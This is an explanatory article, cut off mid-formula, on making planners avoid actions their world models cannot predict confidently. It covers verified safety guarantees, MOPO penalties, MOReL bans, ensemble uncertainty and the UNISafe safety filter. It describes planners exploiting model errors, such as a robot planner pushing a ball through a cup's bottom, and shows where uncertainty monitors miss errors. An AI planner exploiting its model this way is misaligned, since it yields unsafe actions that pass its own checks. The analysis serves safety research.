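# Conservatism Toward Actions Whose Consequences a World Model Cannot Confidently Predict

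## What does it mean for a plan to leave the region a world model knows?

A world model is a mathematical or learned description that predicts the consequences of an action. A planner is a program that uses such a model to compare courses of action and choose one. Robots, self-driving cars and many industrial controllers work this way. Their models predict some situations much better than others, usually because their builders had plenty of data about ordinary conditions and little or none about unusual ones. Conservatism here means making the planner avoid actions whose consequences the model cannot predict with confidence, even when the model's best estimate of those consequences is favorable.

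In an invented example, a controller decides how much water a dam releases into the river below. Engineers have trained a world model on records of past releases between 20 and 60 units, including long runs at 50. The model assigns a value to any proposed release, and higher is better. Nobody has ever measured the riverbank downstream. The controller is comparing plan A, which releases 50 units, with plan B, which releases 90. The model gives a value for both, though no one has ever released 90 units, and the controller must decide what to do with the value for 90.

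### Guarantees relative to a model

The question becomes pressing when someone wants to prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed equipping AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, because testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. The scheme needs a world model, a safety specification that formally states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks, relative to the world model, that a plan or system meets the specification. The paper lists dams among the infrastructure worth securing this way. For the dam, the specification might cap the yearly probability of flooding the town below, and the verifier would have to derive from the model that a given release schedule stays under the cap.

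A proof about plan B holds "relative to the world model", so it establishes only what the model predicts at 90 units. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate those effects conservatively. A model overapproximates when it admits every outcome that could really happen, even if it also admits some that could not. If the engineers don't know how high the river rises at 90 units, an overapproximating model allows every level up to the highest physically possible, and the verifier may approve the plan only if all of them are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model lists a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting what a person will do, and the specification has to hold for each.

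The model need not be complete, since the level of detail it needs depends on what the specification is about. This is sensible, but it means engineers must judge what to include. A specification about flooding doesn't mention riverbanks, yet a bank that gives way floods the town. If the engineers overlook the bank, the verifier can't detect the omission, because it checks only the variables in the model.

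The paper's most ambitious option is to use world models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Physics is unfinished, but its best theories are extremely accurate within certain domains. As a further safeguard, the specification should therefore also rule out any plan that takes the system outside "the domains where our theories are known to be accurate". A plan then fails verification if it leads to bad outcomes or to conditions where the model is not known to be accurate.

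This clause raises two difficulties. First, physicists have a fairly good idea of where their theories stop working, but a learned model comes with no such information, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. Second, they concede in a footnote that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people have to infer from observation because no one can deduce them from physical law. The same problem applies to the dam, because the equations of fluid flow hold at 90 units as well as at 50 but do not determine what the riverbank is made of.

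Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds a programme along these lines. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves £18 million from training specialized AI systems to building tools for modeling and verification. The thesis keeps the aim of a framework that handles ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where there is no good basis for assigning a single probability. It also adds checks during operation that incoming observations still fit the model.

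### How a small error rate adds up

An obvious objection to the whole approach is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's own unreliability, and they give a simple calculation. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan satisfies the specification for n steps according to the model. Then the plan satisfies it in the real world with probability at least

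(1 − ε)^n.

The proof holds as long as the model has not yet been wrong. The chance that the model is right at the first step is at least 1 − ε, and the same bound applies to each later step, given that the model has been right so far. The chance that it is right for all n steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this guarantee falls to about 0.37. To get 0.99 over the same thousand steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001. The true chance of avoiding a violation may be higher than the bound, since a wrong prediction does not always cause one. However, the bound requires that ε limit the error at each step given that all earlier steps went well. If the engineers know only the overall error rate at each step, and errors may fall in any pattern, the safe bound is 1 − nε, which is zero for ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000.

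The harder problem is estimating ε. Engineers can estimate it from records, but the estimate then applies to situations like those in the records. If a plan spends ten steps in conditions where the true error rate is 0.2, the guarantee for those ten steps alone is about 0.11, which is lower than for a thousand steps at an error rate of 0.001. So the bound is reliable only to the extent that engineers can be sure the plan stays where the estimate applies.

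### The confident region and the kinds of uncertainty

The confident region consists of the states and actions for which data or theory supports the world model's predictions well. For the dam, it presumably includes releases of 50 and excludes releases of 90. Researchers call inputs out-of-distribution when they are unlike the data on which a model was trained, but a model's predictions can also fail within the range of its records. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict river flow from weather in 196 Swiss catchments. The largest flow in the training data was 183 millimeters a day, but the trained networks could not output more than 73, whatever the rainfall. They therefore could not predict a flow of 150, even though it was within the range of the data. When the researchers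 fed in heavier synthetic storms, the networks turned a smaller share of the rain into runoff, which is hydrologically implausible.

Uncertainty comes in two standard kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process, such as next week's rain, which more data do not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that "more data" is ambiguous, because it matters where the data come from. In Young's construction, a hidden fair coin fixes the outcome in one setting, and all the training data come from another setting where the coin has no influence. A million more observations from the training setting leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, while one observation from the other setting removes it. The dam differs in that flows at 60 provide some information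 about flows at 90, but the engineers may still learn less about plan B from another decade of releases between 20 and 60 than from a single trial at 90.

Engineers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes the usual convention, which counts the uncertainty in each member's own predictions as aleatoric and the disagreement among members as epistemic. The paper also discusses where this convention goes wrong. Suppose the dam's engineers have trained an ensemble of five models.

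| | Release | Values from the five members | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 50 | 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 | 6 |
| Plan B | 90 | 2, 8, 12, 14, 14 | 10 |

The members' predictions for plan A differ by at most 0.2 because of the long runs at 50, but their predictions for plan B differ by 12. A controller that uses only the mean prediction chooses B.

An ensemble's members can disagree only within their hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds the learner can consider. Many theorems about learning assume realizability, which means that the true world is in that set. When it isn't, the model is misspecified. *JUCAL* gives the example of fitting only straight lines to a strongly curved relationship. The members settle on much the same line, and the ensemble classifies the misfit as aleatoric, as if the process were noisy. According to *JUCAL*, this inconsistency disappears with sufficiently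 expressive models, which is true for curves. But a more flexible function of the same inputs helps little when an input is missing. A consequence of an action is an unmodeled effect if no variable in the world model represents it. The dam's effect on the riverbank may be an example.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately five language models could turn descriptions of simple games into formal world models. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. On average, the results reproduced between 31% and 56% of the reference's structure, depending on the language model, and they also added a good deal that the reference did not contain. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because the comparison penalizes a model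 that merely divides the same situation into finer states. Still, these were games with known rules, and even a flawless planner will plan for the wrong game if its model gets the game wrong.

### Why planning seeks out a model's errors

When a world model makes occasional errors, the share of bad plans is usually larger than the share of errors, because a planner tends to choose options that the model overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option should be expected to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Its illustration, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all truly worth zero, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates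 averages 0.85. This average rises with the number of options, to about 1.5 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred, and a planner compares thousands.

The effect gets stronger when some estimates are much noisier than others, as they are at the edge of the data. Suppose plans A and B both have a true value of 6, and the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for A and 4.5 for B. The planner would choose B half of the time, and when it did, it would overrate B by about 3.6 on average. With nine more plans as poorly understood as B, and independent errors, it would choose A only about once in a thousand times. This happens without any bias toward the unknown, because noisier estimates are more likely to be far too high. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward a prior expectation, and shrinking noisier estimates more, which works if one knows roughly how noisy each estimate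 is.

Practitioners call the result model exploitation. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that a robot planner tasked with getting a ball into a cup kept trying to pass the ball through the cup's bottom, because the learned physics model allowed it. Nothing in the planning objective discourages this. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that the training data come from experts, while the planner adjusts actions only to improve the predicted result. The planner therefore readily arrives at action sequences no expert would produce, where the model's errors are large and compound.

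Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed this process in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* They ran a standard planner on published world models and executed its current best plan after every round of search. In each round, the planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and fitted a distribution to those, from which it sampled the next round. On a task called Wall, where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the share of successful plans peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner had discarded a working plan on 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

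Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems in this way, and the other six lost at most 8%. Faulty position labels in the training data also contributed to the failures on Wall, and the test did not let the planner replan along the way. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range found in the training data, the loss on Wall dropped from 52% to 37%, and the loss on a task of moving a cube with a robot arm stayed at 16%. The plans that still failed combined individually familiar actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted, so whether a plan stays in the confident region depends on the sequence as well as on each action. At the dam, a rule such as "never release more than 60" would still allow a plan that alternates between 20 and 60 in a way never tried before.

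There is a mathematical result in the same direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that it ranks one way and reality ranks the other way. The paper proves that, if the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or one of the two rankings is trivial because all policies come out equal. Taken alone this is less alarming than it sounds, since the reversal may be tiny and the planner may never meet it. The more useful part concerns reversals larger than some tolerance τ. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the probability the model gives to any event after any single action. Reversals larger than τ cannot occur as long as the planning horizon is at most

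H = ½ [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)].

H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each further step into the future. With δ = 0.001 and a tolerance of one step's full reward, H is about 33 steps. That is short for a model whose probabilities are never off by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Because δ is the worst error anywhere, a single badly modeled region shortens the horizon for the whole model.

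### Three responses and two reasons for being wrong

The controller's designers can respond to the disagreement over plan B in different ways. They can subtract from each plan's value a penalty that grows with the spread among the members' predictions. B leads A by 4, so the choice switches to A once B's penalty exceeds A's by more than 4. They can instead rule out B by forbidding any release outside 20 to 60. Or they can assume the worst and judge each plan by its lowest predicted value, which is 5.9 for A and 2 for B. (Fuller versions of this last approach replace the five members with a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the planner treats as all admissible.) All three approaches can lead to plan A here, but their choices can differ in other cases. A large enough predicted gain can outweigh a penalty but not a prohibition. Under the worst-case rule, B would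 become acceptable if the member that predicts 2 predicted 6.5 instead, however much the others disagreed.

The model can be wrong about a plan because data are scarce or because a variable is missing. At 90 units, the data are scarce. The model includes the relevant quantities, but nobody has observed them at that level, so a careful trial would help. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a warehouse robot's model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the data contain none of the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange says the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The condition of the riverbank is a missing variable, and it affects both plans. The five members make similar predictions for plan A because their data include many releases of 50, but none of those records includes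 a measurement of the bank. If long flows at 50 are slowly washing the bank away, neither the spread of 0.2 nor the range of the records gives the controller any reason to hold back.

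## How can a planner penalize or forbid steps its model is unsure of?

Much of what researchers know about penalties and prohibitions comes from offline reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring, usually by trial and error. In the offline version, the program must instead learn its policy from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards before it acts in the world. The dam's controller is in this position, with its records of releases between 20 and 60 units.

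A model-based method trains a world model on the dataset, then trains the policy on simulated runs, called rollouts, inside that model. The policy can therefore outperform the behavior recorded in the dataset. But if the policy moves toward states where the model is too optimistic, no real outcome corrects it. Two groups published remedies in May 2020, and researchers still compare new methods against both.

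### MOPO: a price on uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, left the policy free to go anywhere in the model but changed the reward it receives there. At every simulated step, the policy gets

r − λu,

where r is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the price of a unit of uncertainty. The method first trains an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts an average next state and a standard deviation around it. It then starts short rollouts from recorded states, subtracts the penalty from each reward, and trains the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on a mixture of real and simulated steps.

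The penalty has a derivation behind it. Let V(s) be the true value of a state, meaning the discounted reward that the policy would really collect from there onward. Imagine that the policy runs in the model for the first j steps and in the real world after that, and let W(j) be the total it can expect. W(0) is then the policy's true value, and as j grows, W(j) approaches its value in the model. W(j + 1) and W(j) differ in one transition, which comes from the model in the first case and from reality in the second. So

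W(j + 1) − W(j) = γ^(j+1) × E[V(next state in the model) − V(next state in reality)],

where γ is the discount factor and the average runs over the states that the policy reaches after j steps in the model. Adding up these differences cancels everything in between and leaves the model's value for the policy minus its true value. The total error is therefore a discounted sum of one-step errors.

To bound it, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that the model's prediction is never further than ε from reality in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Each bracket is then at most ε/(1 − γ), and the discount factors add up to γ/(1 − γ). This gives

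|model's value − true value| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 99, while the highest possible value is 100. The bound therefore allows a model that misplaces one percent of the probability at each step to misestimate value by almost that maximum.

Part of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the sum lets the model misplace another 1% at every step forever, which eventually comes to more than all the probability there is. In fact, the model's predictions and reality still overlap by at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps, the same kind of product as in the guarantee for a verified plan. If the model gets the rewards right, this leads to

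1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 49.7 for the same numbers. With ε = 0.05, the older formula gives 495, which is meaningless on a scale that ends at 100, and the newer one gives 83.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches the bound of 49.7, so nobody can tighten it without further assumptions. In one world, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, the same state has a 1% chance at each step of leading to a state that gives no reward. Most models are presumably wrong in less damaging ways, but the bound does not distinguish those errors from the worst case.

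The penalty comes from the same sum. If u is at least as large as the model's true one-step error everywhere, and λ = γ/(1 − γ), then a policy's penalized value in the model never exceeds its true value. For γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a step with an error of just 0.01 is penalized by 0.99, nearly the largest reward a step can bring. Hardly any steps would be worth taking if a planner followed the theory exactly.

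Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's return is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the uncertainty that π accumulates. The factor of two arises because the penalty is subtracted from π's return once, and the model's estimate of that return may be too low by up to the same amount. The policy that produced the dataset should accumulate little uncertainty, so the learned policy should not do much worse.

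All of this depends on having a u that covers the error, and nobody has one. MOPO uses as u the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, an estimate that Yu and colleagues say "lacks theoretical guarantees". Its users choose λ by hand. By the usual convention, the standard deviation a member predicts isn't epistemic uncertainty. Later methods more often use the spread between the members' average predictions.

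The dam's engineers also have such a spread, but in the predicted value of a plan rather than the next state. The standard deviation of the five predictions is about 0.06 for plan A and 4.56 for plan B. With λ = 1, plan A is worth 5.94 and plan B 5.44, so the controller releases 50 units. With λ = 0.5, A is worth 5.97 and B 7.72, so it releases 90. The choice changes near λ = 0.89, and the engineers can't determine from the records whether λ should be above or below that value.

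### MOReL: a ban

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the theory, a pair is known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α in total variation. In the practical version, the method trains an ensemble of four models and labels a pair unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. When a simulated policy reaches an unknown pair, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step gives a low reward, −κ. The policy is trained in this altered model.

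For the dam, the largest distance between two members is 0.2 for plan A and 12 for plan B. Any threshold of at least 0.2 but less than 12 sends plan B to HALT without affecting plan A.

The ban handles errors outside the known region, but errors inside it still add up much as before. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, a policy's value in the altered model can still exceed its true value by 2γα/(1 − γ)², even if the model's rollouts start from the right states. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, that gap is 198, while possible values range only from −100 to 100.

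The ban can also reduce the return, by an amount that depends on when the best policy would first have entered the unknown region. With the same discount, the loss can be the full 200 if the policy would have entered at once, but only about 1.3 if it would have entered at step 500. Kidambi and colleagues show that no method limited to the same data can do much better in the worst case.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It ends a rollout that enters the uncertain region and counts all later reward as zero, with no further penalty. This deters a policy only if it could expect positive reward elsewhere.

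The two approaches differ most in whether a high enough prediction can outweigh uncertainty. If all five members raised their predictions for plan B by 1, the spread would stay the same, and at λ = 1 plan B would be worth 6.44, which is more than plan A. Under the ban, B would remain forbidden however much the predictions rose, because the planner ignores what the model predicts beyond the border.

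Yu and colleagues regard the penalty's leniency as an advantage, since a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. This is reasonable when the prediction is roughly right, but the optimizer's curse still applies. Among a hundred equally uncertain plans with independent errors, the largest overestimate averages about 2.5 standard deviations, and a penalty with λ = 1 subtracts only one.

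A ban's weakness is that it doesn't penalize plans that fall within the threshold. If the engineers had set theirs at 12.5, plan B would have passed and won with its full 10.

### What the benchmark scores measured

Both groups tested their methods on simulated robots that learn to run or hop from recorded data. On D4RL, a standard collection of such datasets, a score of 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, MOPO beat the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets, averaging about 37 against 24. They also used MOPO to train a robot to jump while running, using recordings of running. It scored 4,017, against 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best run in the data, so the policy could still improve on the recorded behavior despite the penalty.

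Kidambi and colleagues reported an average of 64.4 for MOReL on the same 12 D4RL tasks, against 36.6 for MOPO. Without the ban, their policies improved at first and then often got worse as training continued, as expected when a policy exploits its model. These scores don't establish that bans work better than penalties, because the two methods also used different training algorithms, and MOPO averaged about 70 in later comparisons on a newer version of the datasets.

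Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a more serious problem with these scores in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the learned model with the benchmark's own simulator, which makes no errors, so the uncertainty was zero and every penalty of this kind disappeared. Policies trained in a perfect model should have done at least as well as before, but the benchmark scores of MOBILE, a leading successor to MOPO, fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets, in one case from 112.6 to 6.1.

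The cause is how these methods combine short rollouts with estimated values. Training estimates the value of a state from the next reward plus the estimated value of the state that follows. The methods stop each rollout after a few steps to keep model errors from building up. Some states are so far from the data that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. Training uses the estimated values of these edge-of-reach states to update the values of earlier states, but it never updates the edge-of-reach values themselves, because no rollout continues from there. If one of these values starts out too high, the policy heads toward that state and the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

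Sims and colleagues checked this explanation in a small artificial environment, where correcting the values of 0.4% of states was enough to make learning work again. They also checked whether errors in the predicted rewards could instead explain the inflated values on D4RL. That would have required predicted rewards of around a hundred million, but they stayed below 10.

The penalties helped because ensembles tend to disagree more far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so the penalty incidentally lowered value estimates that were far too high. Sims and colleagues propose a direct remedy, RAVL, which trains several value estimates and uses the lowest. With the perfect simulator, RAVL scored 101.6 on a dataset where MOBILE scored 17.2.

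"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that the learned models for the D4RL benchmarks are very accurate, and that less accurate models may still need a penalty on model error alongside the paper's remedy. A planner that simulates each plan to its end doesn't have the edge-of-reach problem. Still, a good D4RL score is weak evidence that a penalty finds the places where a model is wrong.

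In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty altogether. They consider a slot machine with two arms, one that pays half the time and one that never appears in the data. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times larger for the unseen arm than for the familiar one, so a high enough λ makes the agent pull the familiar arm forever, however good the other is. Such a penalty is a mild version of planning against the worst model that fits the data, which researchers call a robust Markov decision process. Their agent instead trains on many plausible versions of the unseen arm and learns to try it briefly before committing. A brief trial risks only a small loss for a possible large gain, but a bad release of 90 units could flood a town.

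On the robot tasks, their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and runs each rollout in a single one of them. A rollout stops when the disagreement exceeds any in the dataset, but unlike MOReL, NEUBAY does not penalize stopping. Rollouts routinely last 64 to 512 steps, and this length also reduces the harm from unreliable value estimates. At a discount of 0.99, the estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.05 after 300.

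NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL tasks, and the best penalized method in the comparison, VIPO, averaged 83.6. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY, the average barely moved for small λ, then fell to 73.1 at λ = 1 and 57.4 at λ = 5. (Their λ multiplies the uncertainty relative to its average in the dataset, so it isn't comparable with the λ for the dam.)

Results vary widely around those averages. On one hopping task, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across all 33 datasets in the study, NEUBAY did worst where the data came from decent but narrow behavior, and was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 such datasets. The dam's records are also of this kind. Tuning is a further problem across the field. Ni and colleagues follow the common practice of choosing a method's settings by how well the finished policy performs in the true environment. At the dam, tuning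 λ that way would require releasing 90 units to see what happens.

### Does disagreement follow the error?

Penalties and bans both rely on the ensemble disagreeing most where the model is most wrong, as do robot safety filters that veto actions based on disagreement. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found encouraging early evidence for this. It compared several uncertainty measures with the true error during a rollout of a hopping robot, and ordinary ensemble variance followed the error most closely.

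In 2025, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* applied MOPO's penalty to real robots, using the disagreement among five predictors as u. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model on recordings of a four-legged robot. Disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, but it badly understated their size. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the spread were right.

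One reason is that the released code feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, so differences between the members' predictions never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. The members also share part of their network, so they can disagree only about what that part passes on.

Singh tested one robot with one gait on a small dataset and trained no policy, so the test doesn't show how much the wrong scale would hurt. Scale probably matters more for penalties than for bans, because a ban needs only a sensible threshold and uncertainty estimates that rank steps correctly, while a penalty also needs estimates of the right size. MOPO's derivation requires u to cover only single-step error, but Singh found that even single-step errors were larger than the spread implied. A larger λ can correct for this if the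 spread is too small by a constant, known factor. If the dam's ensemble reports half the spread it should, an engineer who wants a penalty of 0.5 per true standard deviation has to set λ to 1, and that correction alone changes the decision from B to A.

Disagreement can also fade during a rollout while the error remains. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a popular kind of world model that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state changes. When they started rollouts from unfamiliar states, the predictions tended to drift back toward situations common in the training data, whether or not the real system did. The ensemble members then agreed again, although the prediction was still wrong. If the familiar situations had high rewards, the predicted return was too high. Models that work directly on positions and speeds tended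 to become visibly unstable instead, which raises the disagreement. The evidence for the drift itself is mostly visual, and Berger and colleagues present it as an observation rather than a settled finding.

Some newer methods no longer penalize uncertainty one step at a time. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that per-step penalties ignore how uncertainty about the dynamics affects long-term reward, and builds that uncertainty into the objective. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) reweights the ensemble's members, and distinguishes between drawing a new member at every step and keeping one for a whole rollout.

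In the dam example, suppose the controller plans to release 90 units on each of five days, and the predictions for plan B apply to each day separately. If the controller draws a new ensemble member every day, good and bad predictions partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 10 around an average of 50. If it keeps the same member throughout, the total ranges from 10 to 70, with a standard deviation of about 23. The second calculation is correct if the members differ over a lasting fact about the river, though the result still depends on how good the ensemble is.

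How reliably disagreement indicates error also depends on how the actions are chosen. For an ensemble that predicts image features, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, simulated a robot pushing a T-shaped block and measured prediction errors in physical distance. Disagreement ranked the errors fairly well one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but this fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout. When they made the floor slippery, the one-step error grew to 2.8 times its normal size while disagreement fell by about a quarter, so a penalty proportional to disagreement would also have fallen. Changing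 the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

Khan and Šiljak attribute this to training data in which friction never varied. The predictors did not need information about how the block moved after a push, so they made little use of it. All three ensemble members made the same mistake on the slippery floor. A more varied ensemble would probably not help, because its members would still not use the information that distinguishes one floor from another. The experiment used only three lightly trained members and a single task. Khan and Šiljak do not claim that MOPO or MOReL fail, since those methods use low-dimensional states rather than images.

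## How is the edge of the confident region found in practice?

A planner that bans unfamiliar steps needs a score for how unfamiliar a step is and a threshold at which the ban begins. It also has to act early, because a robot that detects the edge of the confident region only after crossing it may have no safe way back. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses all three problems for robots that act from camera images. Its system, UNISafe, is a safety filter, meaning it checks each action proposed by another policy or a human operator and substitutes a fallback if it classifies the action as unsafe.

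### The teleporting car

UNISafe uses the kind of world model that Berger and colleagues studied. The model's compressed internal state is called a latent state, and a classifier trained on labeled images marks the latent states that show a failure. The filter learns from states the model predicts, without new images, so it picks up the model's mistakes.

One of these mistakes is easy to see in a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must stay out of a circular area and a rectangular one. The training data contain no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When Seo and colleagues had the model predict a drive into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is safe.

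After the jump, the predicted state resembles thousands of states in the training data, so a detector that takes only the predicted state as input does not flag it. But the transition is unusual, because the data contain no example of that action from that position. A detector that takes both the starting state and the action as input can flag the transition.

Seo and colleagues compared a density model fitted to states alone with one fitted to pairs of states and actions. A density model estimates how common an input was in the training data. They used a version of the task where the car had to stay within 0.6 meters of a center line and none of the 1,000 training drives strayed further. The filter based on states identified 56% of the unsafe states, and the one based on pairs identified 87%. Balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe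 states, rose from 0.77 to 0.92.

### Separating disagreement from noise

UNISafe itself uses an ensemble. After training the world model, Seo and colleagues freeze it and train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a normal distribution, whose width stands for noise. To isolate the disagreement between the networks, UNISafe computes the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

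u = H(average of the members' distributions) − average of H(each member's distribution),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the part that the members attribute to noise. If all members predict the same distribution, the terms are equal and u is zero. UNISafe uses H = −log ∫p(x)²dx because this version has an exact formula for mixtures of normal distributions, which a robot can evaluate quickly enough to act on.

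The dam's ensemble shows what this does. If all five members expect noise with the same standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

u = −log[average of exp(−d²/4σ²)],

where d is the difference between two members' predictions and the average runs over all 25 ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. With σ = 1, u is about 0.002 for plan A and 1.08 for plan B, and five members that disagreed completely would reach log 5, or 1.61. With σ = 5, plan B's score falls to 0.31, although the five predictions are the same as before, because distributions that wide overlap heavily. The weakness is that the members have to extrapolate the noise level to 90 units too. If they overestimate it, u understates their disagreement.

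In the car task, the calibrated filter based on this measure reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94. A cruder measure, which uses the variance of the members' mean predictions and ignores noise, reached 0.93. The car task contains little noise, so accounting for it made little difference.

### What the threshold guarantees

UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that turns any score into a test with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose the dam's engineers keep 99 past releases out of the training data, compute u for each and sort the results. The only assumption is that these releases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The next release's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of the old scores.

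Successive steps of one robot run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the last, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole runs. For each held-out run, they find the score that 95% of its steps stay below, then choose the threshold from the sorted list of those scores. A new run of the familiar kind then has at least a 95% chance of having no more than 5% of its steps flagged. They avoid using each run's highest score, because a single noisy estimate could raise the threshold and let unfamiliar steps through.

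The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the share of hazards that the filter misses. It would hold even if u were a random number, because the argument about ranks doesn't depend on what u measures. The engineers' calibration included no releases of 90 units, so the 5% figure can't be used to estimate how often the test would catch one.

The threshold still matters a lot. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3 in the car task, balanced accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.71, and the filter identified only 43% of unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced balanced accuracy only to 0.90. The calibrated value worked so well partly because the task was designed so that the data ended where the hazard began.

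A guarantee about how many failures will be missed requires examples of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets a user show the robot an image of something to avoid, and calibrates a measure of similarity on pairs of images labeled as showing the same kind of failure. This calibration guarantees that the measure detects a chosen share of such failures. But the guarantee holds only for failures like those in the labeled pairs, and there are no pairs to label for a hazard nobody has encountered.

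A small calibration set adds some uncertainty about the threshold's true false-alarm rate. For a task with real wooden blocks, Seo and colleagues used 30 held-out runs and aimed for a rate of 10%. By the formula in their appendix, a set of that size has about a 4% chance of giving a threshold whose true rate exceeds 20%.

### Avoiding the border in advance

A detector alone would tell the robot that its next step is unfamiliar, which may be too late. UNISafe combines the detector with reachability analysis, a technique from control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Let ℓ(z) be positive when the latent state z is acceptable and negative when it is a failure. The safety value V then satisfies

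V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that follows. V(z) is the lowest ℓ that the robot will meet from z onward if it acts as well as possible, so a negative value means that failure has become unavoidable. UNISafe replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

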